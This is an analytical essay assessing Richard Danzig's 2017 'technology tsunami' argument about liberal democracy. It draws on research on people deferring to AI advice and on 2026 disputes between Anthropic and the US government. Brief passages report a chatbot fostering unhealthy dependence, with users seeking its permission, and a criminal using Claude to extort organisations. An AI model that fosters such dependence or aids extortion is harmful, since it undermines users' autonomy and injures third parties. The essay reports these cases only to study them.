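# Richard Danzig's "technology tsunami" and the liberal world order

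## What did Danzig argue in 2017, and what does the word "tsunami" claim?

Richard Danzig is an American lawyer and defence adviser who was Under Secretary of the Navy from 1993 to 1997 and Secretary of the Navy under President Bill Clinton from November 1998 to January 2001. He later advised Barack Obama's presidential campaign and chaired the board of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. In August 2017 he published *An Irresistible Force Meets a Moveable Object*, a fifteen-page essay on what rapid technological change may do to liberal democracy and the world order that the United States built around it. He wrote it for the Aspen Strategy Group, a forum on international affairs, in response to a request to reflect on technology and "the liberal world order". Lawfare, a website on law and national security, published it in its research paper series. Goldsmith (2017), a co-founder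 of Lawfare, recommended it to readers the same day in *Richard Danzig on The Technology Tsunami and the Liberal World Order*.

Danzig never defines the liberal world order. The phrase usually refers to the system of alliances, open trade, shared rules and support for democracy and individual rights that the United States led after 1945. Scholars dispute whether such an order ever existed. Those who believe it did point to the growth of trade and the lasting alliances among democracies. Sceptics answer that the United States backed dictators and broke the rules when they were inconvenient, and that fear of nuclear war did more than liberal principle to keep the great powers from fighting. The dispute weakens Danzig's argument less than one might expect, because he describes the order as something America has been "seeking to achieve" since the war, and a country can lose the means or the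 will to pursue an aim it never achieved.

His thesis is that a "technology tsunami", meaning rapid, simultaneous and mutually reinforcing change in many technologies, will probably transform both American liberal democracy and its pursuit of that order. He gives four grounds:

- Machines that predict people's wishes and do their work weaken the idea that each individual is the best judge of his or her own interests.
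- Cheap and powerful tools give terrorists, criminals and corporations capacities that only states used to have.
- Other countries are catching up with the United States, and they copy its inventions faster than before.
- Dangerous technologies in more hands raise the risk of accidents and of emergent effects, the unforeseen results of interaction between systems that their makers designed and made safe separately.

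Danzig keeps returning to a comparison with authoritarian states, which he thinks face much the same pressures with fewer scruples about individual rights.

### One future among many

Danzig asks his readers to treat all this as "one among many possible futures", and says he may be wrong in every respect. He had already argued in *Driving in the Dark* (2011), a paper on military planning, that long-term predictions about complex matters will probably fail, however credible they seem at the time. He cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had put more than 27,000 questions about politics and economics to 284 experts and found few signs that expertise made them better forecasters. Danzig added that American defence planners in 1990 did not anticipate the breakup of the Soviet Union, Japan's lost decades or anything like the attacks of September 11, 2001. He recommended that the Pentagon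 keep trying to predict the future but also prepare to be wrong, by deciding faster, buying equipment that adapts to new uses and building more of it for the short term.

In that paper he also distinguished prediction, which picks out a particular course of events, from foresight, which identifies the variables that matter and a range of possible futures. The 2017 essay is odd by that standard. It identifies the variables but describes a single, dark future instead of a range, and it offers no counterpart to the practical remedies of 2011. Danzig also often sounds surer than his caveat, calling the transformation "the soundest expectation" and writing that the existence of the tsunami "can hardly be doubted".

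The two can be reconciled. Danzig is confident that present technologies push in certain directions, but much less confident about the outcome once politics, economics and other forces have pushed back. Read this way, his claim is about pressure, which makes it easier to defend than a forecast and also harder to refute, since a liberal order that is still healthy at the end of the century may have been under strain throughout. Evidence against him would have to show that the technologies, on balance, push the other way.

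### Is change speeding up?

The essay names nine fields: 3D printing and related techniques, artificial intelligence, big data analytics, biology, nanotechnology and new materials, robotics, quantum computing, space operations and virtual reality. Danzig argues that invention and its spread have accelerated in all of them and will continue to. He proposes that advances in computing and communication speed up the other fields by giving more people cheap instruments and easy ways to work together. Growing populations, wider technical literacy and larger capital markets amplify the effect.

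Danzig's main statistical support comes from *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), in which Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected the cost and production histories of 62 technologies and used them to test six proposed laws of progress. They used hindcasting, which meant fitting each law to the early part of the record, using it to forecast the later part, and measuring the error. One of the laws was a general form of Moore's law, on which cost falls by a constant percentage each year (cost = B·e^(−mt), where t is time). Another was Wright's law, from 1936, on which cost falls by a constant percentage with every doubling of the total number of units ever made (cost = B·x^(−w), where x is that total). Wright's law gave the best forecasts.

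Danzig quotes the finding that technologies tend toward "constant exponential growth rates", but a constant rate does not accelerate. If a cost halves every two years, it halves as quickly in 2010 as it did in 1990. Steady exponential progress can still overwhelm people because the gains compound, and perhaps that is all Danzig needs, but it is not what he wrote. He also observes that the yearly number of scientific papers has doubled every 9.7 years since the Second World War. That rate is steady too, and it measures effort more than invention.

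The price of reading a human genome is a better example of real acceleration. It fell at about the pace of Moore's law from 2001 to 2008 and much faster afterwards. Danzig gives $46,774 for January 2011, $3,970 for January 2015 and $1,245 for October 2015. If the price had halved every two years from January 2011, it would still have been around $9,000 in October 2015. But genome sequencing is only one technology, and it is well known for its unusually fast progress.

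Other work on technological forecasting gives Danzig's argument mixed support. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, a 2017 study of the breakthrough technologies picked by MIT's *Technology Review*, found those forecasts poor, which should lower confidence in lists of promising fields, including Danzig's nine. But it proposes watching instead for rapid improvement in electronic components and the products built from them, which is close to Danzig's view of what drives the other fields. Progress also looks less regular when measured by country. *Technological knowledge progress*, a 2023 test of similar laws on 66 developing and emerging economies, found mixed evidence.

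Even if technology is accelerating, politics will not necessarily change faster too, because people have to take up an invention before it can upset anything, and organisations take things up slowly. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, recorded in July 2025, Danzig remembered his law firm greeting the personal computer as a fine thing for word processing, and complained that the Pentagon, though fully aware of AI, had yet to "get out of bed". Slow adoption delays a technology's benefits and some of its disruptions, but not the harm that quicker adopters can do. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) opens with a similar warning that AI is changing digital security faster than the mechanisms society has relied on to protect its systems. Danzig's claim is therefore more plausible as a claim about the strain that builds up when invention moves faster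 than institutions.

### Printing presses, telescopes, factories and the pill

Danzig opens with historical examples to show that technology can overturn a political order. The printing press and Galileo's telescope undermined the Church, the industrial revolution produced the modern state and both capitalist and Marxist economies, and birth control, along with other forces, changed the position of women.

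Gutenberg was printing in Mainz by the 1450s. Luther published his theses in 1517, and the religious wars that followed the Reformation lasted until 1648, so the upheaval took nearly two centuries. It also had no single beneficiary. Danzig himself quotes the historian Fernand Braudel: "We cannot say whom the printing press served." The telescope is the weakest of the cases because, although it ended the Church's authority over astronomy, the Church's political power declined mostly for other reasons. Galileo turned a telescope on the sky in 1609, the Inquisition condemned him in 1633, and his book stayed on the Church's index of forbidden works until 1835.

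The industrial revolution is the strongest case in scale, and the only one in which many technologies changed together, as they do in a "tsunami". But it was slow. About 150 years passed between the first factories and the first Marxist government, in 1917. Danzig's causal claim is also weaker than it looks, because in 2025 he told ChinaTalk that capitalism and the nation-state emerged from the spread of markets after 1500, long before steam power. Some historians defend each account, but the causes differ.

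Of Danzig's historical examples, birth control changed society fastest. American regulators approved the contraceptive pill in 1960, and within a generation women's education, marriage and employment looked very different, though Danzig acknowledges that other forces contributed. The example is odd because the pill gave individuals more control over their own lives, which is what liberals want. Much the same is true of the printing presses that broke a monopoly on doctrine. The historical cases suggest that technology threatens whatever order is established, which is now a liberal one. They give no reason to think that technology favours authoritarians, so Danzig has to rely on the body of his essay to support that claim.

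The argument also makes a mistake that Danzig warned against in *Driving in the Dark*, which is to count successes (the numerator) without asking about failures (the denominator). People admire Churchill's foresight about Hitler, he noted, and forget Gallipoli. The opening of the 2017 essay includes only cases in which technology remade a political order. It leaves out China, where printers used woodblocks for centuries before Gutenberg, and movable type from the eleventh century, yet imperial government lasted until 1912. Danzig gives counterexamples himself in the essay's third part, where he credits nuclear weapons, computing, radar and telecommunications with strengthening American dominance after 1945. A fair test would start from a list of major technologies chosen without regard to their political effects, and then count the upheavals. The four examples show that technology sometimes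 remakes a political order, but they don't support the essay's stronger claim about "the soundest expectation".

### What the image adds

The word "tsunami" fits Danzig's argument poorly. A tsunami is sudden, it comes from outside the place it hits, and nobody can steer it. Danzig's last lines refer to "this century's technology tsunami", but a change that takes a century is not sudden. It also comes from within the liberal world order, which promoted capital markets and scientific collaboration across borders (American researchers wrote 19,141 papers with Chinese co-authors in 2011, about twice as many as a decade before). Danzig lists both among the things that speed up invention. He also allows that encryption can protect privacy, that trade sustains the order even as it strains it, and that "all trends produce counter-trends", which suggests that people can do some steering. If costs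 fall because people build more units, as Wright's law holds, then governments and companies help decide what becomes cheap when they decide what to build.

In the conclusion, Danzig replaces the wave with another image, in which the tectonic plates of technology are shifting and four fault lines have opened. Movement along faults causes most tsunamis, but the two images imply different timing. Plates creep for centuries and then slip at a moment nobody can predict. Danzig had made a similar comparison in a 2011 paper, where he quoted the historian Niall Ferguson, who likened the First World War to an earthquake on a populated fault line, a danger that everyone knew about and nobody could date. The earthquake comparison fits the 2017 argument much better than the wave does, though it leaves people just as little to do.

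The title suggests yet another reading. It alters the old paradox of an irresistible force meeting an immovable object, which is a paradox because a world containing one cannot contain the other. Danzig had also used it in 2011, with unpredictability as the immovable object and the human appetite for prediction as the irresistible force. In 2017 the force is technology and the object is the liberal order, which is now "moveable", so the paradox disappears and the order gives way. That is more fatalistic than the essay's last sentences, which leave the order's survival open. "Moveable" could also mean that the order can adapt, but Danzig does not spell this out.

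Others have since used the same word. In May 2024 Kristalina Georgieva, the managing director of the International Monetary Fund, warned that AI would hit the labour market like a tsunami (Confino, 2024). At Davos in January 2026 she used the image again, this time for something already under way, with young people losing the entry-level tasks on which they would have started their careers (Fortune, 2026). She recommends preparation, and The Free Press Journal's *A Tsunami Is Hitting Labour Market With AI* (2026) pairs the image with a call to invest in skills. Preparing people is how one responds to a wave, but it leaves out the question of whether employers might introduce the technology differently. The image also leaves out part of Georgieva's view. In another report from the same panel, she argues that higher pay at the top could spill over to workers on low wages (Fortune, 2026).

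It is harder to establish whether a word like "tsunami" changes anyone's views on policy. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a large study of the metaphors that members of the public use for AI, treats them mainly as evidence of attitudes people already hold and find hard to put into words. Finding out whether wording changes attitudes requires an experiment, such as the one described in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Participants answer questions about AI, read texts that describe an AI system in either human or plain terms, and then answer again. A separate "Doomsday" group reads articles about severe, large-scale risks. That group comes closest to Danzig's readers, but its texts differ from the others in content as well as language, so a shift in its opinions could not be attributed to imagery. A test of "tsunami" would have to keep the facts the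 same and change only the metaphor, which neither study does.

Danzig's comparisons had changed by 2025. In the ChinaTalk interview he likened AI to the coming of the market, saying that someone living in 1500 could not have guessed how the move from feudalism to capitalism would change families, cities, public health and government. He credited Karl Polanyi with dating that transformation to the years between 1500 and 1700, although Polanyi's book places the decisive break in nineteenth-century England. Danzig expected AI to bring change of the same magnitude in perhaps less than a decade, though he said later in the interview that timing is the hardest thing to predict.

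Danzig's other comparison is with European governments facing the New World in 1500. They knew it mattered, had fantasies about what it held (a Northwest Passage, a Fountain of Youth), and carried their rivalries across the ocean. A HeraldNet columnist has used the same comparison to describe trying to understand AI from other people's reports. Both men adopt the Europeans' point of view. "Tsunami" would have been more accurate for the people already living in the Americas, who had no part in the decision and caught smallpox from the newcomers.

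Danzig offered his interviewers several metaphors for AI, then told them, "No single metaphor captures AI." In that conversation he relied most on the idea of co-evolution, which is hardly a metaphor. He means that the technology changes what people and institutions do, and their choices about uses, money, data and data centres change what the technology becomes. He applies the idea to the dangers as well, since a government that mistakes an accident for a cyber attack may do more harm than the accident. On this account, a legislature or a navy helps cause the change when it decides what to fund and what to forbid, a role that the word "tsunami" leaves out.

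## How could technology weaken liberal ideas of the individual?

Danzig's first ground concerns private life, and he expected members of a foreign policy forum to wonder why they should care. His answer is that ideas about the individual are the foundation of liberal thought, so a country that revises them will also revise its aims abroad. Danzig's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Liberal democracy treats each person as the best judge of his or her own interests.
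2. Machines come to anticipate people's preferences and weigh their opportunities better than the people themselves do.
3. People therefore hand more and more decisions to machines.
4. The reason for leaving authority with the individual weakens.

Danzig relies for his conclusion on the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoting his book *Homo Deus* (2015). Harari argues that liberalism gave authority to the "narrating self", the part of the mind that tells people a story about who they are, and let it choose in the polling station, the supermarket and the marriage market. In his view, this made sense while nothing else knew people better. Once a system knows people better than that self does, Harari writes, it would be "foolhardy" to leave the self in charge. Danzig neither defends nor qualifies this argument. He considers only the objection that people can still overrule the machine,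 and answers that they seldom do and that the need for speed and accuracy will often prevent it.

### Does better prediction confer authority?

Harari's conclusion depends on the unstated premise that whoever can best predict a person's choices should make them. Few people accept this when the predictor is another human being. A wife may know exactly what her husband will order in a restaurant, but he still gets to order. Predictions also rely on past behavior. A program that has studied a smoker's purchases can forecast that he will buy cigarettes tomorrow, but he may be trying to quit, and the forecast doesn't show whether he should quit.

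John Stuart Mill defended individual choice in two ways in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and that a person's way of living has value because it is "his own mode", whether or not it is the best one available. Better prediction threatens only the first defence. The second can hold without it, as it has in medicine. Doctors have long known more than patients about disease, yet during the twentieth century courts increasingly required them to get the patient's consent. The second defence would also still apply in one of Danzig's own examples, a New York hospital whose computer system forecast schizophrenia better than people could, for reasons its developers couldn't explain.

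It also matters who owns the technology, since the owner may use accurate predictions about people for its own purposes. Danzig cites a retailer that could tell from a woman's purchases of lotion that she was probably pregnant, and that wanted to use this knowledge to sell her things.

Danzig could reply that he is predicting what people will believe, whether or not they should. Bad arguments often persuade voters, and habit can weaken an ideal that nobody has refuted. This seems the better reading of him, and it makes his case depend on evidence about what machines can do and how people respond.

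### What the Facebook study measured

Danzig writes that an algorithm given ten Facebook "likes" predicts a person's "other preferences" better than a work colleague does, and that it outperforms a friend with 70 likes, a family member with 150 and a spouse with 300. The numbers are right, but the study measured personality rather than preferences. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), by Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell, used likes to estimate how 86,220 volunteers had scored on a 100-item questionnaire measuring openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Friends and relatives rated the volunteers on the same traits, but with only a ten-item questionnaire, according to the University of Cambridge's account of the work. The computer's estimates had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own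 answers, compared with 0.49 for the friends' ratings.

That gap is small. In *Does a Computer Know Your Personality Better Than Your Friends?*, a blog post from Hogan Assessments, which sells personality tests, a reviewer of the original paper says the computer would correctly place someone above or below average 78% of the time, and friends 74.5%. This conversion suits scores that take only two values, so it overstates both figures. For traits that follow a bell curve, they are nearer 69% and 66%. The reviewer adds that the computer and the friends had picked up largely different things, which is a reason to consult both.

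A more important limitation is that the researchers counted a judgment as accurate when it agreed with what people said about themselves. This adopts the liberal assumption that the individual is the best judge of himself, so the main comparison could never show that a computer knows people better than they do. More relevant to Danzig's claim, the computer's scores predicted some outcomes in people's lives better than self-ratings did, in tests that covered drug and alcohol use, political attitudes and health, among others. But a person's questionnaire score is a much weaker predictor than the person himself, who knows, for example, how much he drinks.

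### Following the robot

Danzig cites an experiment with a staged fire as evidence that people defer to machines. Paul Robinette and colleagues reported it in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). Volunteers followed a robot to a room, and the researchers then set off smoke and alarms. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door the volunteers had used to enter. All 26 followed it, though half had watched it perform badly minutes earlier. In further trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

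Danzig rightly calls the experiment limited. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), most of the volunteers were students, and a hidden researcher was steering the robot. People did question the robot when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. Because no comparison group followed a human guide, it is also hard to tell whether the volunteers trusted the robot as a machine or would have followed anyone in a smoky corridor who seemed to know the building.

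The experiment also fits poorly with Danzig's claim that people delegate more as machines get better, because these people followed a bad one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found something similar in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked 3,132 people obscure questions about films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and chose the questions so that the AI's advice would be wrong. In one of the five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could consult it. In another, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76. When the researchers paid ten cents for a right answer and took away ten for a wrong one, people asked for advice slightly less often and got 17% right. The questions were trivial, though, and people may defer more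 easily when they don't care about the answer.

People do seem to defer to AI on things they care about. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in Britain talk for twenty minutes with GPT-4o, then a popular OpenAI model. Some discussed their health, careers or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed personal matters said they had followed the advice, against 59.5% of the control group. The figure stayed above 60% even for high-stakes advice. Those who had received personal advice ended up no happier than the control group. These results are self-reported, and the study did not compare AI with human advisers, so it cannot show that people defer to AI more than to a friend.

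Taking advice is also different from giving up one's judgment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) count deference as a loss only if it leads people to hold false beliefs, adopt values that are not really theirs, or act against their own values. They looked for signs of this risk in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand. Some users called the chatbot "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Others sent messages it had written for them and later regretted doing so. Users rated the riskier conversations higher than average, so training a model to please users will not necessarily protect their independence.

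People are pickier about moral advice. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, cite an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. In their own five-day trial with 992 people, repeated use changed how users saw the AI more than tailoring the model to them did. This again suggests that familiarity explains the change better than superior insight does.

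So people do hand over decisions to machines, as Danzig expected, but often to machines that are not reliable enough to justify it. This worry differs from Harari's. If machines really made better decisions than people, as in his story, deferring to them would be reasonable and liberals would need a new argument. But if people defer by mistake, the old argument still holds, and better design or higher stakes may reduce such mistakes.

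### Danzig's later reply

Danzig partly answered his own essay five years later in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022). He argues that people have been handing decisions to impersonal systems for centuries, and that machine learning belongs to the same family as markets and bureaucracies. Markets reduce the world to prices and bureaucracies reduce it to entries on forms, which lets them handle more information than any one mind could. These older systems also seemed inhuman at first. Danzig quotes the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, who described the market system as "born in agony", and observes that hardly anyone now calls markets artificial.

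Governments learned to regulate these systems, usually after a disaster. The United States created the Securities and Exchange Commission after the crash of 1929, and tightened the rules again after the internet bubble and the crisis of 2008. Danzig expects the regulation of AI to develop the same way. He recommends supervising intelligent machines the way an office supervises junior officials, with probation, audits and wider powers only after good performance.

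Liberal democracy developed alongside markets and bureaucracies, so delegating decisions to such systems cannot by itself destroy it. In 2017 Danzig worried that machines would hold too detailed a picture of people, but in the 2022 paper he thinks people resent these systems mainly for reducing them to a few data points and then misjudging them. He warns that a machine with a fuller picture of its users would leave them with less privacy and make them easier to manipulate.

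I would not push the comparison too far.

A market sets the price of bread but leaves the shopper to decide whether she wants any, while a chatbot can influence what she wants. People got used to markets, but they may still have lost something in the process. Danzig concedes that machines are spreading much faster than the older systems did, which leaves less time to work out the rules.

### The technocratic state

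In his 2017 essay, Danzig describes the rival to liberal democracy as the technocratic state, which uses data and machines both to serve and to control its population. He thought China was "groping towards" this model, and he did not know whether it or the American one would spread further, even within the United States. If officials with good data already know what citizens want, elections look like a clumsy way of finding out, which weakens the case for relying on individual judgment.

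His example was China's social credit system, a 2014 plan to rate the trustworthiness of citizens, companies and officials by 2020. He noted that only local and sectoral pilots existed as of July 2017, and that American credit scores and security clearances do something similar. The deadline passed without a national score for individuals. China instead has a patchwork of records and blacklists, which mostly cover companies' compliance with regulations and debtors who defy court judgments. Courts can bar these debtors from flights and fast trains. Some towns tried points schemes, but in December 2020 the central government told local authorities to stop inventing penalties that had no basis in law.

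Social credit is therefore a poor example, and China's Covid health codes are a better one. In 2022 officials in Zhengzhou turned the codes of more than a thousand bank customers red, which kept them from travelling to protest about their frozen savings. The government later punished the officials, but the episode showed how easily a public health tool can be used to control people.

Predicting dissent is harder. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang tested AI censorship on Chinese data and found that it became less accurate as earlier censorship and repression increased. People who fear punishment hide their opinions, so the data contain less of what the censor needs. Accuracy fell further in crises, when people start to say what they think. Danzig observes in his 2022 paper that bureaucracies get information by command and markets by seduction,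 and that all such systems suffer when the information is distorted. People in a liberal society have less reason to lie, so it should produce better data about what they want.

However, a government can control people without knowing what they think. Martin Beraja and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. Cameras only have to identify the people who turn up, so Yang's result is much weaker evidence against a state's ability to frighten its citizens than against its ability to know what they want.

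### Privacy, the body and work

Danzig regards privacy as necessary for freedom, because people who are always watched cannot safely oppose a government or a powerful company. The advice experiments also suggest a link between privacy and delegation. When Luettgau and colleagues gave the model personal details about its users, the share who followed its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect is small, but it gives companies a reason to collect more personal data. Liberal governments can set limits, and the European Union has banned certain kinds of social scoring since February 2025.

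Danzig expected a struggle over control of one's own body comparable to the one over slavery. He asked what would happen once parents could select embryos for intelligence or adults could enhance their own, and he imagined that China might go first. But he noted in a footnote that Chinese rules allowed licensed clinics to test embryos only to avoid serious disease or treat infertility. In 2019 a Chinese court jailed the scientist He Jiankui for creating gene-edited babies. By 2025 American companies, including Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, were offering parents predictions of their embryos' intelligence. Selection for intelligence thus arrived first through individual choice in a lightly regulated market rather than through an authoritarian state, and nothing like the conflict over slavery has followed.

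The loss of work is the most serious of these pressures, since work gives many people an identity as well as an income. Danzig thought a state-guaranteed income would replace only the income. He relied on a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 352 machine learning researchers, who collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, and a 10% chance within nine. He called this the consensus of the experts, but they disagreed. Asian respondents expected it in 30 years and North Americans in 74. When asked instead about automating every occupation, respondents collectively gave a 50% chance within 122 years. Danzig took the difference for a further delay, but the two questions are nearly the same, and the gap mostly shows how much the answers depend on wording.

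Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, who gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. Both dates were earlier than before, which brought the experts closer to Danzig's view, but the two forecasts were still inconsistent. Evidence from actual jobs in 2025 was mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 13% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no measurable effect of chatbots on pay or hours in Denmark. Neither result is much evidence about identity. Better evidence comes from the 1930s, when Marie Jahoda and colleagues visited Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed, and found that the unemployed withdrew from clubs, politics and even the library. That supports Danzig on the importance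 of work, though the villagers were also poor, and they became more apathetic than rebellious.

### From domestic strain to world order

Danzig connects these strains to world order in two ways. He thinks individual self-rule is at the core of the example America offers the world, so the example loses its appeal if Americans stop believing in self-rule. Countries with fewer scruples may also adopt machines, drugs or genetic techniques that liberal countries then have to match.

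The claim about appeal is the weaker one. Danzig gives no evidence that foreigners admired the United States for its theory of the individual, and he credits much of its appeal since the Second World War to the success of capitalism. People elsewhere use chatbots too, so a general loss of self-reliance would not make America look worse than other countries. America would lose more of its appeal if authoritarian governments delivered better jobs and faster growth, but that is a separate argument.

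The claim about matching at least has a mechanism, but that mechanism works only where the unscrupulous choice quickly brings a large advantage. War may be such a case, if an army that keeps a human in the loop loses to one that doesn't. Embryo selection is not, because its first beneficiaries would need two decades to grow up, and Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the highest-scoring embryo would add only about 2.5 IQ points on average. States sometimes refuse to match each other even in weapons. Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union went on to build an enormous one in secret. The United States could take this risk partly because it had nuclear weapons, and a country with less of a lead might have chosen differently.

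## How could technology move power away from liberal states?

Danzig's second and third grounds concern power that liberal states lose to others, first to private actors and then to foreign governments. Many people already worried about terrorists or giant corporations before 2017, but Danzig adds that both gain new strength from the same technologies. Commercial satellites, data analysis and malware now let small groups carry out the kind of surveillance and espionage that only elite intelligence agencies used to manage. Social media helps them recruit, encryption hides their messages, and drones let them attack from a distance. Corporations gain power from the same data, networks and encryption.

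### Everyone a threat to everyone

Danzig takes his account of the consequences from *The Future of Violence* (2015), by Benjamin Wittes, a co-founder of Lawfare, and Gabriella Blum, a law professor at Harvard. They predict that every individual, group, company and state will soon be able to threaten the security of every other, which will weaken the state relative to its citizens. They expect this to release much creativity, but also "unaccountable freedom to do great harm". They call that prospect Hobbesian, after Thomas Hobbes, the philosopher who thought life without a strong ruler would be a war of all against all. Wittes and Blum also expect defence to spread along with attack, and private companies to do more of the defending. Danzig points out in a footnote that this burdens human rights groups, which face the same hackers as governments on far smaller budgets.

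The prediction is hard to test because it is about what people could do. Some events since 2015 fit it. In May 2021 a criminal gang's ransomware led the operator of the largest fuel pipeline on the American East Coast to shut it for several days. From late 2023 the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, used drones and missiles to drive much of the world's container shipping out of the Red Sea, though they had a lot of help from Iran. But deaths from terrorism worldwide peaked around 2014 and were far lower ten years later, even though the tools kept getting cheaper, which suggests that access to tools is not the main limit on what terrorists do.

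Danzig's earlier research suggests that technology's power to weaken liberal states depends largely on the skill of those who use it. In 2011 he and several colleagues published a study of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had money, trained scientists and years without police interference, but its biological weapons failed, and the subway attack killed about a dozen people when it might have killed thousands. Its members lacked the practical knowledge that comes from experience.

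AI may supply some of that knowledge. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that a shortage of experts is the main reason cyber attacks have stayed small, and that AI agents, which pursue goals with some independence, will ease that shortage. He is writing about how states use cyber weapons, but a gang with one competent hacker presumably gains more from AI agents than an agency with thousands. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them.

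### Do authoritarian states cope better?

Danzig thinks authoritarian governments have an advantage here because they have fewer scruples about individual rights and treat companies as agents of the state. American companies see themselves differently. A senior figure at one of the thirty largest told him, "Our goal is to be like Switzerland: neutral and engaged with all."

China fits this description better than Russia does. A 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations to assist with intelligence work, and in November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech. The Kremlin used Wagner, a private army, as its agent in Syria, Africa and Ukraine, until Wagner mutinied in June 2023 and sent a column towards Moscow. In March 2024, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall outside the city, although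 the Russian police had been free to watch them without regard for civil liberties. Authoritarian rule may usually make companies more obedient, but Danzig does not consider the risk that agents armed by a ruler will turn against him.

Danzig's point about the independence of companies in democracies is better supported. In 2022 Elon Musk made a wartime decision that would normally fall to a government when he refused Ukraine's request to extend Starlink, his satellite internet service, to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

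### Anthropic and the US government

Two disputes in 2026 tested how far an AI company can resist its own government. The first began over a contract, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In late February and early March, President Trump and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and forbade military contractors to do business with it.

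Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly restricted model might shut down in the middle of a military operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

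Much of the disagreement within the appeals court was over the word "manipulate" in a law about people who sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from a technology trade association, explains that the majority took the word to cover anyone who controls how a product works, whatever the motive. Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant saboteurs and deceivers. On the majority's reading, an American supplier can count as a security risk for openly insisting on a contract term. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, since it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

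The second dispute concerned the release of new models. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for the most advanced models and expressly ruled out licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The measure cut off access to Fable for Americans as well as foreigners until 1 July, although the Brennan Center (2026) describes it as a ban on foreigners using the model. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

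Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing without a law. He allows that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries that a president could secretly favour one company, or give one political party early access to a model before an election. Conner's think tank opposes the administration, but groups with different politics reached similar views. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as involuntary preapproval in practice, and the James Madison Institute, which favours free markets, warned that vetting models in advance could quickly make Washington resemble Beijing. The framework was still secret in October.

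These events count against the strongest fear about private power, that companies are beyond government control, because the government can remove a company's best products from the market. Danzig made the weaker claim that the liberal state did not know how to make corporations share its approach to security, which still seems right. The government could punish Anthropic, but months later the company was still defending its restrictions in court.

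The events give more support to his fear of a less liberal state, since punishing a company for refusing a military use comes close to treating it as an agent of the state. The resemblance to China is limited, because Anthropic criticised the government in public, sued it, won one of the two cases and stayed in business. The pressure also did not arise as Danzig had imagined, with a frightened public demanding authoritarian rule after a disaster.

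Danzig also neglects the possibility that private power protects a liberal order. A company that refuses to help with mass surveillance limits the state, as an independent newspaper does. The government can reasonably reply that nobody elected Anthropic, and that an army should not need a supplier's permission for a lawful operation. Congress could settle the matter by deciding which uses are lawful. Until it does, contracts and punishments, rather than legislation, will have to set the limits.

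### Fast followers

RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that restrictions on American models could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. Danzig thinks American leads will be short in any case.

Danzig's account starts in 1945, when the United States had intact factories, wartime laboratories and many of the world's best refugee scientists. Its government drove research and development, and civilian products followed from military ones. Since then, commercial research has overtaken government research, and companies sell the results around the world. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) makes a similar point about AI, that commercial incentives influence what companies develop and how it spreads.

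Danzig thinks the Pentagon could achieve its stated aim of technological superiority and still lose most of the benefit, because fast followers would be close behind and might put an invention to use sooner than the inventor. Technologies that states pursue for superiority therefore "tend to be equalizers".

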